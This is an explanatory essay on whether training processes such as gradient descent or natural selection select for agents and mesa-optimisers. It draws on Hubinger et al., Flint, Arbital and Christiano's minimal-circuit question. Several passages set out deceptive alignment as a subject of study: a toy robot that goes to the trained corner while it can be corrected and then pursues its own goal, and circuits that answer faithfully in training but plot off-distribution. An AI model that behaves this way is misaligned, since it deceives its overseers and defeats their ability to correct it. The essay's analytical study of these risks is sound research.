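# Does optimisation select for agents wherever agents are possible?

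## What separates being able to express an agent from selecting one?

Optimisation is any process that repeatedly changes a system and keeps the changes that improve some measure. Gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters to reduce its error on training examples. Natural selection does something comparable to genomes, because variants that leave more descendants become more common. Most of the literature starts from a loose definition of an agent as something that pursues goals by choosing among actions. Evolution has produced agents, including humans, and since at least the mid-2010s people who work on AI safety have argued that training might also turn a neural network into an agent, even if nobody intended it.

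That a system could contain an agent does not mean that optimisation would put one there. A large neural network has parameter settings that correspond to a huge variety of programs, including a chess engine, a spam filter and many that do nothing useful, and training ends up at one of them. The network determines whether an agent is among these programs, but whether training reaches it depends on the task, the scoring, the starting point and the route training takes.

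### Behaviour and structure

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The *base optimiser* is the outer process that shapes a system, such as gradient descent or natural selection. The *base objective* is the quantity this process improves, such as reward, prediction accuracy or reproductive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the plain word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective the system itself represents explicitly. When a base optimiser produces such a system, the result is a *learned optimiser*, for which they coined the name "mesa-optimiser", after a Greek word for "below".

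Their example of something outside the definition is a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably. A designer optimised it by going through possible shapes and keeping one that worked, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. It serves the designer's purpose without having a goal of its own.

Whether a system such as the cap is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, and its outputs alone don't settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues point out that everything, even a brick, behaves *as if* it were maximising something, because one can always write down an objective that is maximised by doing exactly what it already does.

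The same distinction applies to agents. *Agent-like behaviour* reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances. *Agent structure* is internal machinery that represents goals and a model of the world and uses them to choose actions. In *The ground of optimization*, the independent researcher Alex Flint addresses the behaviour by looking for systems that move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, and a tree qualifies better because it still grows towards its full size after losing some branches. Yet no part of the tree does the optimising while another part undergoes it. Flint compares the tree with a robot that moves a vase. A few changes to the robot's memory would make it move the vase to a different spot, but making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require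 altering the genetic code in all its cells at once. A goal that can be changed while the rest of the system keeps working is decent evidence of agent structure, and the tree has no such goal.

Agent structure usually involves a search procedure, as Alignment Forum's *Agent structure problem* notes, but a search procedure alone doesn't make an agent. One of Flint's examples is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through, the program still converges on the right answer. The program is an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but it has no model of the world and takes no actions in it, so "learned optimiser" is a broader category than "agent".

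A *look-up table*, the opposite extreme from search, stores a response for each input and computes nothing further. A large enough table could hold every response an agent would give. According to *Behavior versus structure*, the difference between behaving like an agent and being built like one matters in practice because agent structure carries over to other inputs, while agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* frames the formal question as a filter that keeps only the systems in a class that behave like agents, and asks whether those systems are also built like agents. A result of this kind is a *selection theorem*, which establishes what properties a system will have if it does well under some selection pressure.

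### Expressible, reachable, selected for

A behaviour or mechanism is *expressible* in a system if some setting of the system's parameters, code or starting state would produce it. It is *reachable* if the optimiser can get to such a setting from its starting point by the steps it takes. It is *selected for* if the optimiser favours it because of its effect on what the optimiser rewards. A behaviour can be expressible without being reachable, or reachable without being selected for, and noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a small enough game to show how.

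A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A table with one move per arrangement can play perfectly. Suppose a base optimiser fills in such a table, learning each entry separately. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, the result will never be a learned optimiser, however long training continues, because the table only stores moves and can't carry out a search. So anyone who says that a system can express something, such as perfect play, has to specify whether they mean the behaviour or the mechanism behind it.

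Suppose a neural network big enough to run the search replaces the table. It tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to the end of the game, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. There are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, so the search takes little computation. Suppose also that training could produce this search. Simple rules already play the game perfectly, so a base objective that counts wins, draws and losses would still give the rule-follower and the searcher the same score. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a base optimiser does not need to produce a learned optimiser for this game.

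Reachability fails for a different reason. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms are local, which means they move by small steps and mostly keep the steps that help. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a process can arrive at a learned optimiser only if a path of more or less steady improvement leads there. This could be a problem for search in particular, because a half-built game-tree search that lists the moves but can't yet compare their outcomes may play no better than no search at all. The steps towards a working search would then bring no improvement. The severity of the problem depends on how well training can get through stretches where performance stays flat or gets worse, a question that Hubinger and colleagues consider likely to be critical but leave open. Training may therefore never reach the best-scoring program in the whole space.

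### A world that can compute anything

Conway's Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway defined in 1970, is a good place to watch expressible and reachable come apart, because its entire physics fits into a few lines. The board is an infinite square grid, and each cell is either live or dead. All cells update together, and each one's fate depends on its eight neighbours, diagonals included:

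- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.
- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies.

A horizontal row of three live cells becomes a column after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. After another step, the column becomes a row again. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Another small pattern, the glider, travels diagonally across the board.

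People have built whole computers from parts like these. Life is Turing-complete, meaning it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) describes this as well known. Life can also simulate every other two-dimensional cellular automaton, meaning any flat grid of cells that update by a fixed local rule. Turing-completeness means that for each program, some starting pattern runs it. If an agent's reasoning is a computation, some pattern in Life carries out that reasoning.

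To say that Life can express an agent is to say that someone could set up such a pattern under favourable conditions. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) note that all the methods they know of for simulating unbounded computation in Life need the rest of the grid to be empty, or at least not to interfere. No known pattern behaves predictably regardless of what surrounds it. Sensing and acting on the grid outside the pattern also requires a good deal more than running a calculation.

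If each cell of an infinite grid starts live or dead on the toss of a coin, every finite pattern, however complicated, occurs infinitely often. David Eppstein makes this point in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009). His example is a glider gun, a machine that emits a stream of gliders, at the centre of an otherwise empty square a million cells on a side. The chance of finding this pattern at any particular location is one in 2 to the power of a trillion.

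On a finite grid, a specific pattern of *n* cells has a probability of 1/2ⁿ at each position, so a grid of *A* cells should contain about *A*/2ⁿ copies. For a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, the expected number drops below one at around 199 cells, which is roughly a 14-by-14 square. More than one pattern might work, but each doubling of the number of acceptable patterns raises this limit by only one cell, and a working computer in Life is vastly bigger than 14 by 14.

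The rules might also assemble large machines out of small pieces over time, but observation suggests that they mostly do the reverse. Random regions settle into a scatter of small still or blinking objects, which enthusiasts call ash. Eppstein cites counts by Achim Flammenkamp, in which an oscillator called the pulsar turned up about once per 20,000 objects and the figure-8 once per 33 million. A much larger census has been running since 2015. According to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*, by 2 June 2026 its participants had run more than 587 trillion random 16-by-16 patches, each on an otherwise empty board, and had counted some 7.3 quadrillion leftover objects of 553,848 types, or one type per 13 billion objects. These patches are tiny, so the census can't rule out something stranger on an astronomically large board. Still, most of the interesting patterns that Eppstein discusses came from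 human engineering and combine hundreds of parts. *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) includes an estimate, presented as a guess, that gliders arise naturally from small random starts but that the odds of a glider gun doing so resemble those of all the air in a room gathering in one corner.

Salo and Törmä proved that a certain finite patch can appear at one step only if it was already in place at the step before, so the dynamics can never create it, through collisions or otherwise. The patch is still expressible, because anyone can draw it on the starting grid, and it can sit inside a finite configuration that never changes.

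Simple rules can still generate complicated things unaided. *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (2023) reports a rule, also with two states per cell, under which self-replicating formations assemble themselves from random starts. Most earlier self-replicators were designed, and John von Neumann's needed 29 states per cell and a starting structure of hundreds of thousands of cells. What a random start leads to therefore depends on the details of a rule's dynamics, not on universality alone, and has to be checked case by case.

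Life also lacks a base optimiser. Nothing scores the patterns or keeps the better ones, so "reachable" here means only that the rules can produce a pattern. To add selection, someone has to choose an outcome and search for starting patterns that lead to it.

### Flint's control question

Flint proposed an outcome of this sort. Imagine a Life board of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You choose the starting state of a corner region of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The remaining cells are set at random, and you can't see them before you choose. Can you choose the corner's starting state so that after 10⁶⁰ steps the whole board looks like a smiley face?

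The answer to the question as stated is no, because the random part of the board could happen to contain a copy of your corner, turned by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner, with nothing in between. The board would then stay symmetrical under that rotation for ever, so it could never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore relaxed the requirement so that the pattern need only succeed for most random fillings (he suggests 99 per cent) and produce a result close to the target.

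One conceivable way to win is to build an AI in the corner that senses the debris outside, forms hypotheses about it and acts to produce the face. Flint hypothesises that this is essentially the only way, and that any pattern that ends up controlling a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that we would recognise as AI-like. He restricts the claim to patterns that could impose an arbitrary simple shape, which excludes exploding stars.

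A good objection to the hypothesis is that clearing ash may not require an agent. Ash is statistically much the same everywhere, so if any method of clearing it works, that method should work throughout. Finding the method might take a great deal of intelligence, but carrying it out might take only a sweeping machine with a position counter and no inner search. As with the bottle cap, all the intelligence would be the designer's. Nobody has settled whether such a machine exists, though by late 2021 Life enthusiasts thought one for clearing ash was likelier than they had a year earlier. Trees and bacteria also challenge the hypothesis, since they too started small and remade much of the Earth's surface. Flint accepts putting them in the same category as humans and future AIs, which protects the hypothesis but stretches the meaning of "AI".

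Even if he is right, and a successful search for patterns that solve the control question has found an AI, the search might not succeed. The corner has 10⁴⁰ cells, so it has 2 to the power of 10⁴⁰ possible starting states, and a process that improves patterns by small changes might never get near one that works. The hypothesis also concerns an objective that requires control of an entire world, whereas most base objectives require much less.

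### The argument for unprompted agents

An early statement of the worry in AI safety is *Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The Alignment Forum's *Mesa optimization* dates the entry to "probably" 2016. A "daemon" is an optimiser that emerges from another system under heavy *optimisation pressure*, the strength with which a process favours better-scoring variants. The main example is natural selection, which worked on DNA until, in one case, the DNA specified brains that did their own goal-directed optimising. Hubinger and colleagues took up the idea, dropped the word "daemon" because of its anthropomorphic overtones, and asked under what conditions such optimisers would arise.

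Neither text lays the argument out in steps. Put together, and read as a case for expecting dangerous agents that nobody asked for, it needs five premises:

1. Agents are expressible in the system.
2. They outscore the alternatives that the optimiser can afford, given the size of the system and the computation available to it.
3. They are reachable.
4. The optimiser's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, does not favour a non-agent that scores just as well.
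5. The resulting agent has goals that reach beyond the task.

The easiest premise to grant for modern systems is that they can express an agent. Hubinger and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks, which feed earlier results back into later computation, learned optimisation algorithms.

Whether an agent outscores the alternatives depends on the task. In noughts and crosses it can't, because a table listing the best move for every position already plays perfectly. Chess looks more promising, since a table of all its positions would be too large to build, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the best programs of 2019 for chess, Go and shogi relied on hand-written tree search. They also give a small model of when internal search improves performance, in which the answer depends mainly on how varied the environment is.

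The premise about inductive bias is needed because training samples only some of the situations that the task could present. Even if agents outscore every alternative within the resource limits on the whole task, a bundle of rules of thumb may score as well as an agent on that sample. Inductive bias then determines which one is selected. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to help learned optimisers and a preference for fast computation to hurt them, so the premise could turn out true or false.

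People tend to overlook whether a learned optimiser's objective extends beyond its current task. A network that searches for good chess moves and forgets everything when the game ends is a learned optimiser, but it gives little cause for alarm. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with some other goal behaves as its trainers want until training is over. One condition they list for this is that the system's objective extends across parameter updates, the changes training makes to the system.

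A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why. A robot on a three-by-three grid is meant to go to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It makes five runs, and training can correct it only after each of the first two. If the robot cares about all five runs and understands the set-up, it goes to A twice and then to B three times. If it went to B first, training would correct it and it would reach B only once. A robot that cares only about the current run goes to B immediately, and training corrects it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear what would favour a goal that spans several runs, but they think the most likely setting is training that itself rewards planning across runs.

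### A guarantee and a forecast

The Arbital entry says only that a system under a lot of optimisation pressure "can turn into an optimizer or even an intelligence". The blog post *AI systems as Optimization daemons* quotes a bolder passage that shares several sentences with the Arbital entry. In that passage, enough computing power spent on a general enough policy simply "spits out a new optimizer", but two sentences later the wording weakens to "could potentially happen".

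"Can" is the right verb for Arbital's purpose, which is engineering. The entry asks that at least one of four conditions hold wherever anyone, or any AI, applies optimisation pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create a daemon, and people know this reliably.
- The space of solutions is so restricted that it contains no daemons, however hard the optimiser pushes.
- The AI that does the optimising understands the problem well enough to avoid creating reasoning systems outside itself.
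- Any subagents it creates share all of its goals and safety properties.

The condition on the solution space requires that the space cannot express an agent. Our table for noughts and crosses meets it. Arbital's entry says that a three-layer, non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion neurons "probably" does too. If the space is general enough to contain an agent, this condition cannot guarantee safety, whatever one believes about scores, paths or biases. A guarantee would then need a different proof, for instance that the optimisation pressure is too weak. Around 2016, the entry said that this seemed true of all current systems, but that it wasn't known to be true. That judgement is a decade old, and the reservation is the important part because a guarantee requires knowing that the pressure is too weak.

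So expressibility is enough to refuse a guarantee that training won't produce an agent. Predicting that training will produce one also requires the remaining four premises and some estimate of how likely each is. If, purely for illustration, we take expressibility as given and assign each of the other four a probability of 80 per cent, conditional on the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent.

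Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises can mislead in both directions. The product is only a lower bound on the total probability, because agents could arise in other ways. For example, if agents merely tie with their rivals, the premise about outscoring is false, but an inductive bias towards agents would still produce them. Repeated training matters too, since a 1 per cent chance of an agent per run becomes about a 63 per cent chance of at least one over a hundred independent runs. But runs that share a method and a task are far from independent, and if agents are unreachable for one, they may be unreachable for all. Hubinger and colleagues gave no figure, writing that for realistic training methods it is "less clear to what extent mesa-optimizers will be selected for".

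## When does an optimiser gain by building an agent?

A learned optimiser can outscore its rivals only if working out a response at run time works better than using one prepared in training. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that any level of performance requires some minimum amount of optimisation. The base optimiser can supply it during training by tuning the system's responses, or the system can supply it at run time by searching for a good action in the case at hand. Developers in 2019 mostly used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimisation to happen in training and produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They saw games such as chess as exceptions, because so many positions are new.

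### Dividing a budget

Their model measures optimisation in bits. One bit halves the set of candidate policies (a policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations), so ten bits pick one candidate out of 1,024. The model has four quantities:

- *N* is the number of different situations, or instances, in the environment. Each one needs a completely different policy.
- *P* is the total optimisation the base optimiser can apply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
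- *x* is the optimisation the trained system does for itself, by searching, in each instance.
- *f*(*x*) is the price of that ability, meaning the bits the base optimiser must use up to produce a system capable of *x* bits of search.

After paying for search, the base optimiser has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning responses, and these have to cover all *N* instances. The search itself needs no such division, because the system only ever searches in the instance it is facing. Each instance therefore gets a total of

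(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that the base optimiser arrives at the *x* that makes this total largest, without going over budget.

Suppose we raise *x* a little. Each extra bit of search adds one bit to every instance but takes *f*′(*x*) bits away from tuning, which reduces each instance's total by *f*′(*x*)/*N*. The total stops rising when the gain and the loss are equal, at *f*′(*x*) = *N*. This point is the maximum if each bit of search takes more bits from tuning than the one before. The condition holds only in the interior of the range, so if the available bits run out first, the best *x* is the largest they allow.

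If *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², values chosen arbitrarily to keep the sums easy, then *f*′(*x*) = 2*x* and the best *x* is *N*/2. With ten instances, this means five bits of search, which use 25 of the 10,000 bits. The remaining 9,975 bits give each instance 997.5, and search brings its total to 1,002.5, against 1,000 without search. With a hundred instances, 50 bits of search use 2,500 bits, and each instance's total rises from 100 to 125. With a thousand instances, the formula gives 500 bits of search, which would use 250,000 bits. The 10,000 available bits are enough for only 100 bits of search, with nothing left for tuning, but each instance's total still rises from 10 to 100.

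| Instances (*N*) | Total without search | Best *x* | Total with search | Best total with search if it also has a fixed cost of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 502.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 70.7 |

The last column corrects something unrealistic about *f*(*x*) = *x*², which makes the first few bits of search almost free, although a half-built search may be no use at all. If having any search at all costs 5,000 bits on top of *x*², search pays only in the most varied of the three environments. The changeover comes at about 141 instances and is abrupt. Just below that number the best system does no searching, and just above it the best system puts its entire budget into search. (The switch is this complete because the fixed cost happens to be half the budget.)

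A fixed overhead also makes the best system harder to reach. With a thousand instances, a system with five bits of search scores 9.975, slightly worse than the 10 it would score with none. An optimiser that added search one bit at a time would have to accept several worse systems before reaching a better one, even though the best system in this environment relies entirely on search.

### How far the model can be trusted

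The model's main conclusion, that more varied environments favour more search, doesn't depend on the shape of *f*. Multiplying the total by *N* gives *P* − *f*(*x*) + *Nx*, where *N* appears only in the term *Nx*, so the best *x* never falls as *N* grows. This holds only if *f* doesn't depend on *N*, and I'd test that assumption first if I were building on the model.

Hubinger and colleagues defend treating *f* as independent of the environment because optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it runs, though they concede that the independence won't be complete. This argument fits a completely general search better than an efficient one, because efficient procedures exploit the structure of particular problems. In logic, for instance, nobody knows a fast general method for finding true-or-false values that satisfy an arbitrary formula, but a fast method exists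 for formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables each. A system that uses this shortcut needs extra bits to store it, and the shortcut doesn't help with other problems. A more varied environment may therefore need a searcher that takes more bits to specify.

Suppose the optimisation needed to build in *x* bits of search, *f*(*x*), rises in proportion to the number of instances, so that *f*(*x*) = (*N*/10)*x*². This matches the earlier example at *N* = 10. The total becomes *P*/*N* − *x*²/10 + *x*, and neither term involving search depends on *N*. The best *x* is now five bits and the gain 2.5 bits, whether the environment has ten instances or a thousand. Variety no longer makes search more worthwhile, although search makes up a larger share of the total as the total shrinks. If *f*(*x*) rises more slowly than *N*, variety still favours search, but less strongly than in the original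 example. Hubinger and colleagues argue for something like this but don't measure it.

Running time makes the assumption harder to justify. They note that *x* must have some ceiling, because a trained system has only so much computation available. A search that tries candidates at random needs about 2ˣ attempts to achieve *x* bits, or about a million for 20 bits and 10¹⁵ for the 50 bits in the hundred-instance example. A system can get more out of each attempt if it knows which candidates are promising, but that knowledge is specific to the environment. So a fully general search soon reaches the ceiling, and the amount of optimisation needed to build a search clever enough to avoid it probably depends on *N*.

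The model also assumes that the instances have nothing in common, and even a little overlap changes the result a lot. Suppose 1 per cent of all tuning helps in every instance and the rest helps in only one. A thousand instances then behave like 91 unrelated ones, and the gain from search falls from 90 bits to about 23. If half of all tuning carries over, they behave like two unrelated ones. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is somewhat vague, since an environment can have fixed broad features with random details, or a few broad types with little variation within each. They suggest varying one level while holding the others constant. The number of situations is therefore a poor guide to whether search will help. In chess, for example, nearly every position is new, but a good sense of which positions are strong applies to most of them.

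More optimisation also has to improve the score, which it can't do once a system plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

The model is simplified, but it suggests that if variety favours search, keeping each system's task narrow should make learned optimisers less likely. Hubinger and colleagues mention that developers could build many specialised AI services instead of one general system.

### Short programs and fast programs

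Search may also have an advantage because it can express a complicated policy compactly. Consider a maze with forty junctions on the correct route, each offering a left or a right turn. Listing the turns takes 40 bits. Suppose a general routine that finds its way through any maze takes 500 bits. Lists for twelve such mazes take 480 bits, which is less than the routine, but lists for thirteen take 520. The routine stays at 500 bits however many mazes are added, provided that each maze's layout arrives as input and doesn't have to be stored.

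Hubinger and colleagues use a version with a single maze, so long that listing its turns takes more bits than describing a general solver. With the numbers above, that would be a maze of more than 500 turns. A base optimiser that strongly favoured short descriptions might then produce a system that can solve every maze, even though it trained on only one. Unlike the argument about variety, this one can apply to a single unchanging task. The task does need some structure to exploit, however, because no short routine can reproduce labels assigned at random.

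In an interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Evan Hubinger gave the same two reasons for expecting trained models to search: search is relatively simple and it generalises well. When a searcher and a bundle of heuristics score equally, inductive bias determines which one training produces, so the argument holds only if that bias favours the kind of simplicity that search has.

Description length doesn't measure running time. Suppose the maze has 2,500 squares. A search might visit most of them, whereas a system with a stored route reads off forty turns. If only running time counts, the stored route is better however many mazes there are, apart from the short time needed to look up the right one. If one step counts as much as one bit of description, the searcher's total is 500 + 2,500 = 3,000, and the list's total exceeds that only from the seventy-fifth maze on. If the penalty applies to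 the logarithm of time, the list's total still overtakes the searcher's at the thirteenth maze, because log₂ 2,500 is only about 11. So whether a mixed preference for short and fast programs favours search depends heavily on how time is weighted against length. Hubinger and colleagues expect a time penalty to shift work back into training, where the base optimiser can compute useful rules of thumb ahead of time.

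*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, makes this point against the compression argument. The post traces the intuition that search is simple back to human programmers, who like short code because their time costs more than the computer's. Its extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. Bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but for ten different items it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

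Training a neural network involves different constraints. The post describes it as adjusting a parallel computation with perhaps 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation used for search is unavailable for a better direct policy. A maze search that visits 2,500 squares one at a time wouldn't fit into 50 steps. One that extended every open path at the same time might just fit, since a route with forty turns can be little more than forty squares long. The post concludes that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions nearly enough to make up for the computation that search uses.

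A fixed budget differs slightly from a time penalty, though, because a standard network does the same number of operations on every input and gets no extra reward for finishing early. Search doesn't have to be fast, as long as it fits within the budget and is better than the other uses of the same capacity. The post allows that search could win in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. It also restricts its claim to search, and accepts that training might produce simpler goal-directed control, like that of a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a target.

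Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. In the post, search means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose arguments the post addresses, uses the word for general problem-solving, which can rely on subproblems and analogies and consider few complete solutions. A person who weighs a few dozen options is searching in his sense but hardly in the post's. Another commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics along with an efficient search that uses them. The toy model also produces such mixtures, since its best system for a hundred instances gets 75 bits from tuning and 50 from search.

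### Memory, capacity and DNA

Memory is one of several features of a system that can shift the balance from stored responses towards search, because a system that can save intermediate results doesn't have to finish its computation in a single pass. In the toy model, memory raises the ceiling on *x*. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave recurrent networks as a simple case and described networks that keep information from one episode to the next as "completely hypothetical". Language models that write out their reasoning before answering now use that text as working memory.

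Increasing a model's capacity, the range of algorithms it can represent, makes that range more likely to include a learned optimiser, but it also removes one reason to select one. A tight limit on size favours compact policies. In the maze example, a system with room for 500 bits can't store routes for all twenty mazes, which would take 800, so it has to search to solve them all. A system with room for 10,000 bits can hold either solution, so the size limit no longer favours search.

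Brains evolved under a constraint that neural networks mostly lack. Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each connection in a network directly. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strength of each of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "information funnel" and suggest that it favours compact solutions such as search. If they are right, human evolution is weaker evidence about gradient descent than it first appears, regardless of what biological tests show about when learning is beneficial. A similar constraint could arise in machine learning if one process had to design architectures for many different problems. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* identifies another possible source, which is training spread across many computers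 with little bandwidth between them.

### Can the smallest circuit contain an unwanted agent?

If short descriptions favour search and fast computation disfavours it, a developer might hope to keep out unwanted agents by rewarding computational efficiency. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a precise version of this idea in *Open question* (2018). If you look for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and use it to predict the future, you might get what Christiano, like Arbital, calls a daemon. In this case, the daemon is an agent that predicts well because only good predictors survive selection. Once conditions change, it might give you false predictions that serve its own goals. Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be such an agent.

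A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with no loops. A program can repeat a step a million times with one short instruction, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the step each time. Minimising the number of gates therefore penalises computation as well as description length. It also penalises large look-up tables, which may be quick to consult but need gates to hold their entries.

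Christiano suspected that the answer was no. A circuit might use 1,000 gates to make predictions and another 200 to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. On every training problem, those 200 gates output "yes". If they are replaced with a fixed "yes", the circuit can no longer reach a "no", but it performs just as well in training with fewer gates, so the original wasn't the smallest.

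Turning this into a proof is difficult, because a real circuit may not have a separate block of gates for its motives. Christiano pointed out that the agent's reasoning could be mixed in with the useful computation, or even encrypted, and then no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one. A commenter replied that the procedure needn't be efficient, since the question is only whether a smaller circuit exists. That is correct, but it doesn't show how to prove that one exists. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures are also strongly biased towards simplicity, but he hoped that work on it would produce concepts for harder problems.

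The 200-gate argument also covers only an agent for which good performance is a means to some other end. Another commenter raised the reverse case, using human evolution as the example. Suppose we want the smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans do in some range of environments. A circuit that pursues food and allies directly needs fewer gates than one that derives those aims from reproduction, but it would keep pursuing them in new environments where they no longer helped it reproduce. The respondent accepted the point and limited the original argument to agents that perform well for ulterior reasons.

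In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless offered a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that a circuit with the fewest gates, or the fewest layers of gates, can't be a learned optimiser. Christiano's example doesn't support so broad a claim. The gates removed in his example decide whether to do the task, but a search can also be part of how a circuit does the task, and removing it would then make the circuit perform worse.

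### Counterexamples and a reduction

Some commenters tackled the narrower question with tasks that already involve an agent. One asked for a circuit that predicts what Christiano would say after thinking for *n* steps, for any *n* up to a limit *k*. An obvious design chains *k* copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector to read the answer after step *n*. Leaving out the selector and always reading the last answer saves gates. This works in training if the simulated Christiano resolves not to change his answer after step *n* whenever the input might come from training. If he recognises that an input comes from outside training, he could use the extra steps to plot. The circuit still needs all *k* copies if some training inputs need all *k* steps. This answers the objection that, if the extra steps never change the answer, a single one-step simulator would be smaller still.

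In another counterexample, a circuit predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. It has to model an adversary, but only because the task is to predict one. The commenter then supposed that the opponent knows the later games will differ and plays the training games as if it were a different, beatable agent. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games reproduces this deception, and anyone who relies on it loses the later games.

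Both cases fit a remark by Hubinger and colleagues that tasks involving people may favour learned optimisers, since a system that can reason about optimisers may be able to reuse that machinery to optimise. But in both cases the agent comes from the task, so they don't show that minimising gates would introduce an agent into a task that had none.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) tries to close that gap with a conditional argument. Its "deceptive" circuit is one that does well in training but fails harmfully in some situation. The argument runs as follows:

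1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". Assume that the smallest circuit that performs well enough across the set does so by learning, meaning that it searches for a good model for each task and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the model it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task that begins by selecting one of them at random and then stays with it.
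4. The smallest circuit that performs well enough on the combined task is the same circuit as before, because the performance requirement is the same.
5. When the bad task comes up, this circuit finds and runs the deceptive model. So the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive.

This can happen because the fastest search for a model doesn't necessarily find one that runs fastest. Making the outer circuit small doesn't favour a small or safe model inside it. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

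A commenter pointed out that the formal part of the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches, so any other property would do as well. The proof shows that a smallest circuit for a set of tasks can have the property on one of them if and only if a smallest circuit for some single task can have it. The result is therefore more general, but the formal steps establish little about deception. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be generalised, and replied that the story about learning is meant to make the premises plausible.

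A critic should examine those premises. Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the right one from the start. Programmers use machine learning for image recognition because they can't find a direct program, but the smallest circuit is smallest by definition, however hard it is to find. Hubinger's answer resembles the maze arithmetic, with gates in place of bits. A table grows with each new problem while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough problems the table will be larger. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent.

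The critic conceded that a table would lose on an unlimited range of problems but still expected a collection of very good direct heuristics to beat learning. That seems a fair reply, since showing that search beats a table doesn't show that it beats every alternative. If Hubinger's premises hold, a preference for small circuits can't guarantee safety, but his argument doesn't establish that they hold for any particular task. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the first premise for modern tasks and architectures. In the discussion under that post, its author also notes that gradient descent doesn't select for small circuits, because the network's size and running time are fixed in advance.

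A later commenter on Christiano's question called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" but asked whether the search for small circuits caused the deception. In Hubinger's construction, the small circuit runs its own search, which nobody required to favour efficiency, and that second search produces the deceptive model. If searching for small circuits never produces deception by itself, developers might be able to reward a model for using the same method whenever it does any learning of its own.

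The comment sketches how this could work for a forecast too far ahead for anyone to check. Suppose a model searches unsafely for a smaller model and uses the smaller model to make the forecast, and its evidence is the smaller model's good record on a small training set. It could instead search safely for a smaller model with an equally good record. Where the two forecasts differ, an evaluator who understands why the safe method is safer should trust the forecast it produced, so the evaluation would reward the model for searching safely. The proposal needs safe search to be competitive with unsafe search and an evaluator who knows the arguments. The comment calls it "totally unclear" whether the approach could be applied this way at each level.

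## What has evolution selected for, in nature and in software?

The case for expecting agents to emerge unprompted relies heavily on one precedent, the evolution of humans by natural selection. Humans represent goals, model the world and use both to choose actions, so evolution can build agent structure. But our existence is weak evidence of how often it does, because only an intelligent species can ask the question, and we would be here to ask it whether such species were common or extremely rare. Octopuses are somewhat better evidence. They solve problems flexibly, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system, so complex brains evolved at least twice.

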